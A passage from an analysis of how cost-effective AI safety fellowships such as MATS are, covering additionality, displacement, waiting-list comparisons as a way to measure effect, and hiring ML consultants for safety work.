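cost of a place ÷ (share who do safety research − share who would have done so anyway)

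Suppose a fellowship costs $50,000 per fellow and 80% of fellows become safety researchers. If 40% would have done so anyway, each additional researcher costs $50,000 ÷ 0.4, or $125,000. If 70% would have, the cost is $50,000 ÷ 0.1, or $500,000. A funder can't tell from the 80% success rate which case is true.

Even when a fellowship brings someone into the field who would not otherwise have joined, the total number of researchers may not rise. As with other job training, a former fellow may take a post from someone else, who then leaves the field. The last column of the table assumes that this happens half the time.

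| Would have done safety research anyway | Additional researchers per 100 fellows | Cost of each | Cost of each if half displace someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | $83,000 | $167,000 |
| 40% | 40 | $125,000 | $250,000 |
| 60% | 20 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| 70% | 10 | $500,000 | $1 million |

Displacement may be getting worse. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's shortages, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research programmes in 2026, and thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and people who can judge grants. If Żurek is right, another hundred beginners will mostly compete with each other for jobs, and a government would do better to fund the organisations that could employ them.

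However, these costs leave out speed, which Kidd considers the most important benefit. In the 70% case, if the 70 fellows who would have become safety researchers anyway do so six months sooner, that adds 35 years of research. If the ten additional researchers each stay for five years, they add another 50. The $5 million spent on 100 fellows then buys 85 years of research at about $59,000 each. Without the effect on speed, it would buy 50 years at $100,000 each. So a fellowship that adds few researchers could still be good value, but only if it speeds up the fellows who would have entered the field anyway.

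Even at $500,000 per extra researcher, fellowships may compare well with raising pay throughout the field. If the supply elasticity is 0.5, raising pay costs three salaries a year for each extra researcher. But someone still has to pay the former fellow's salary on top of the $500,000.

### Using the waiting list

MATS already has much of what it needs to measure its effect. Its mentors ranked 189 people for summer 2026, and 63 of them are on a waiting list. Because a mentor was willing to take each of those 63, they are a natural comparison group unless MATS admits them later. MATS could look up everyone's job after 18 months, as it did for its earlier alumni, and count how many in each group work on safety.

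Comparing all 126 offers with the whole waiting list would overstate the programme's effect, because mentors chose the applicants they preferred. A fairer comparison would be between the last few people each mentor accepted and the first few on the same mentor's waiting list, who probably differ little in ability. MATS found that all the information in the applications together explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort.

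MATS has a clearer numerical cut-off earlier in the process, where scores decide who may apply to mentors. Comparing applicants just above and just below it would reveal little about the fellowship's effect. Mentors hardly ever ranked people who had only just passed, so most people in both groups did not get a fellowship.

Researchers could also use past rounds to estimate how much a fellowship helps people get safety jobs. In three cohorts, applicants who did better on a standard coding test were more likely to get in, but their scores had almost no connection with how mentors later rated them. Some people therefore apparently won places because of a test that didn't measure what mentors cared about, which makes selection a little like a lottery. This method works as long as coding skill doesn't help people get safety jobs in other ways. It probably does, at least a little, so the waiting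 list is the better option.

Comparing 126 fellows with 63 people on a waiting list in one round would reliably detect a gap of about 20 percentage points, which is enough to confirm the 40-point gap in the $125,000 example. The 10-point gap in the $500,000 example would take about four rounds. MATS now runs three a year, so that would mean a little over a year, plus 18 months to see what people did next. Comparing only applicants close to the selection cutoff would take longer. Smaller programmes would have to pool their data.

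Many rejected applicants will also try again. About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants, 569 people, had applied before, according to MATS's *10.0 process & design questions*. Others will join LASR Labs or Anthropic's fellowship. If most people on the waiting list join another fellowship, a small gap in outcomes between them and the admitted fellows would show that MATS adds little to what other fellowships offer, but not that fellowships in general are useless. Researchers should therefore record what else people did and count everyone in the group the first decision put them in.

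Comparing applicants near the admission cutoff shows what happens to the next people in the queue, which is what a government needs to know when deciding whether to pay for more places. Some programme staff object that this comparison misses the people who matter most. Someone who works with ML4Good and has rated hundreds of applicants for such courses estimated that the best three people in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 together. But the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help.

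A 2018 study of Dutch grants to young scientists by Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt found that applicants who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much research funding over the next eight years as those who narrowly missed out. A similar result for fellowships would show that a place makes a big difference to the fellow. To find out whether the field gains too, researchers would only have to ask employers, when they hire a former fellow, whom they would have hired otherwise.

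### Researchers in consulting firms

Safety work could also draw on people who already have the skills and have never applied for a fellowship. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (*How much technical talent is there?*, 2026) looked for them in IT consulting firms. They screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that offered machine-learning services and employed about 3.27 million people. From LinkedIn profiles, they estimated that 1,121 of these people were capable machine-learning researchers, with an 80% chance that the true number was between 252 and 3,165. The middle estimate is about two and a half times the number of people MATS had trained by late 2025.

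The estimate is less certain than that range suggests. Schons and colleagues asked two people to rate 585 CVs, then used the ratings to test keyword searches and language models. Their final method found 79% of the real researchers and wrongly flagged 7.4% of everyone else. Among 3.27 million employees, that error rate would produce about 240,000 false positives, compared with perhaps 1,100 real researchers, so the result depends heavily on how they corrected for these errors. The method can also miss people. A keyword-only version found nine machine-learning researchers among 2,000 Anthropic employees.

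They also tested what some firms could do. They approached 97 companies, more than half from outside the list of 403. Twenty applied, and eight took a three-day trial in the summer of 2025. The firms had to extend a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge so that it removed the knowledge in stages, then add the extended method to existing code. Three firms scored above 90% and were recommended, two were recommended conditionally, and three failed.

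This shows that some consultants can do technical safety work, but eight firms that chose to apply are a poor guide to the hundreds of others. No one gave the same task to academics or company researchers for comparison. Schons and colleagues did give it to AI agents using GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which failed every time with scores of 30% to 40%. They concluded that AI couldn't yet replace the better consultants, but those models are more than a year old and far behind current ones. If an agent can do the same three-day job in 2026, it would cost much less than a consultant.

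Hiring consultants should still have high additionality, since few would otherwise do safety research. The firms in the trial charged between $45 and $350 an hour, or $90,000 to $700,000 for a year of 2,000 hours, though two did the trial for free. A funder pays only for the work it orders and doesn't have to guess who will stay in the field. But the work stops when the funding ends, and consultants who then go back to building systems for banks haven't become safety researchers.

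Even the best firms wanted someone else, such as a senior alignment researcher, to decide what to study. MATS also relies on senior researchers as mentors, so funding more fellows and more consultants at once could leave both groups short of supervision.
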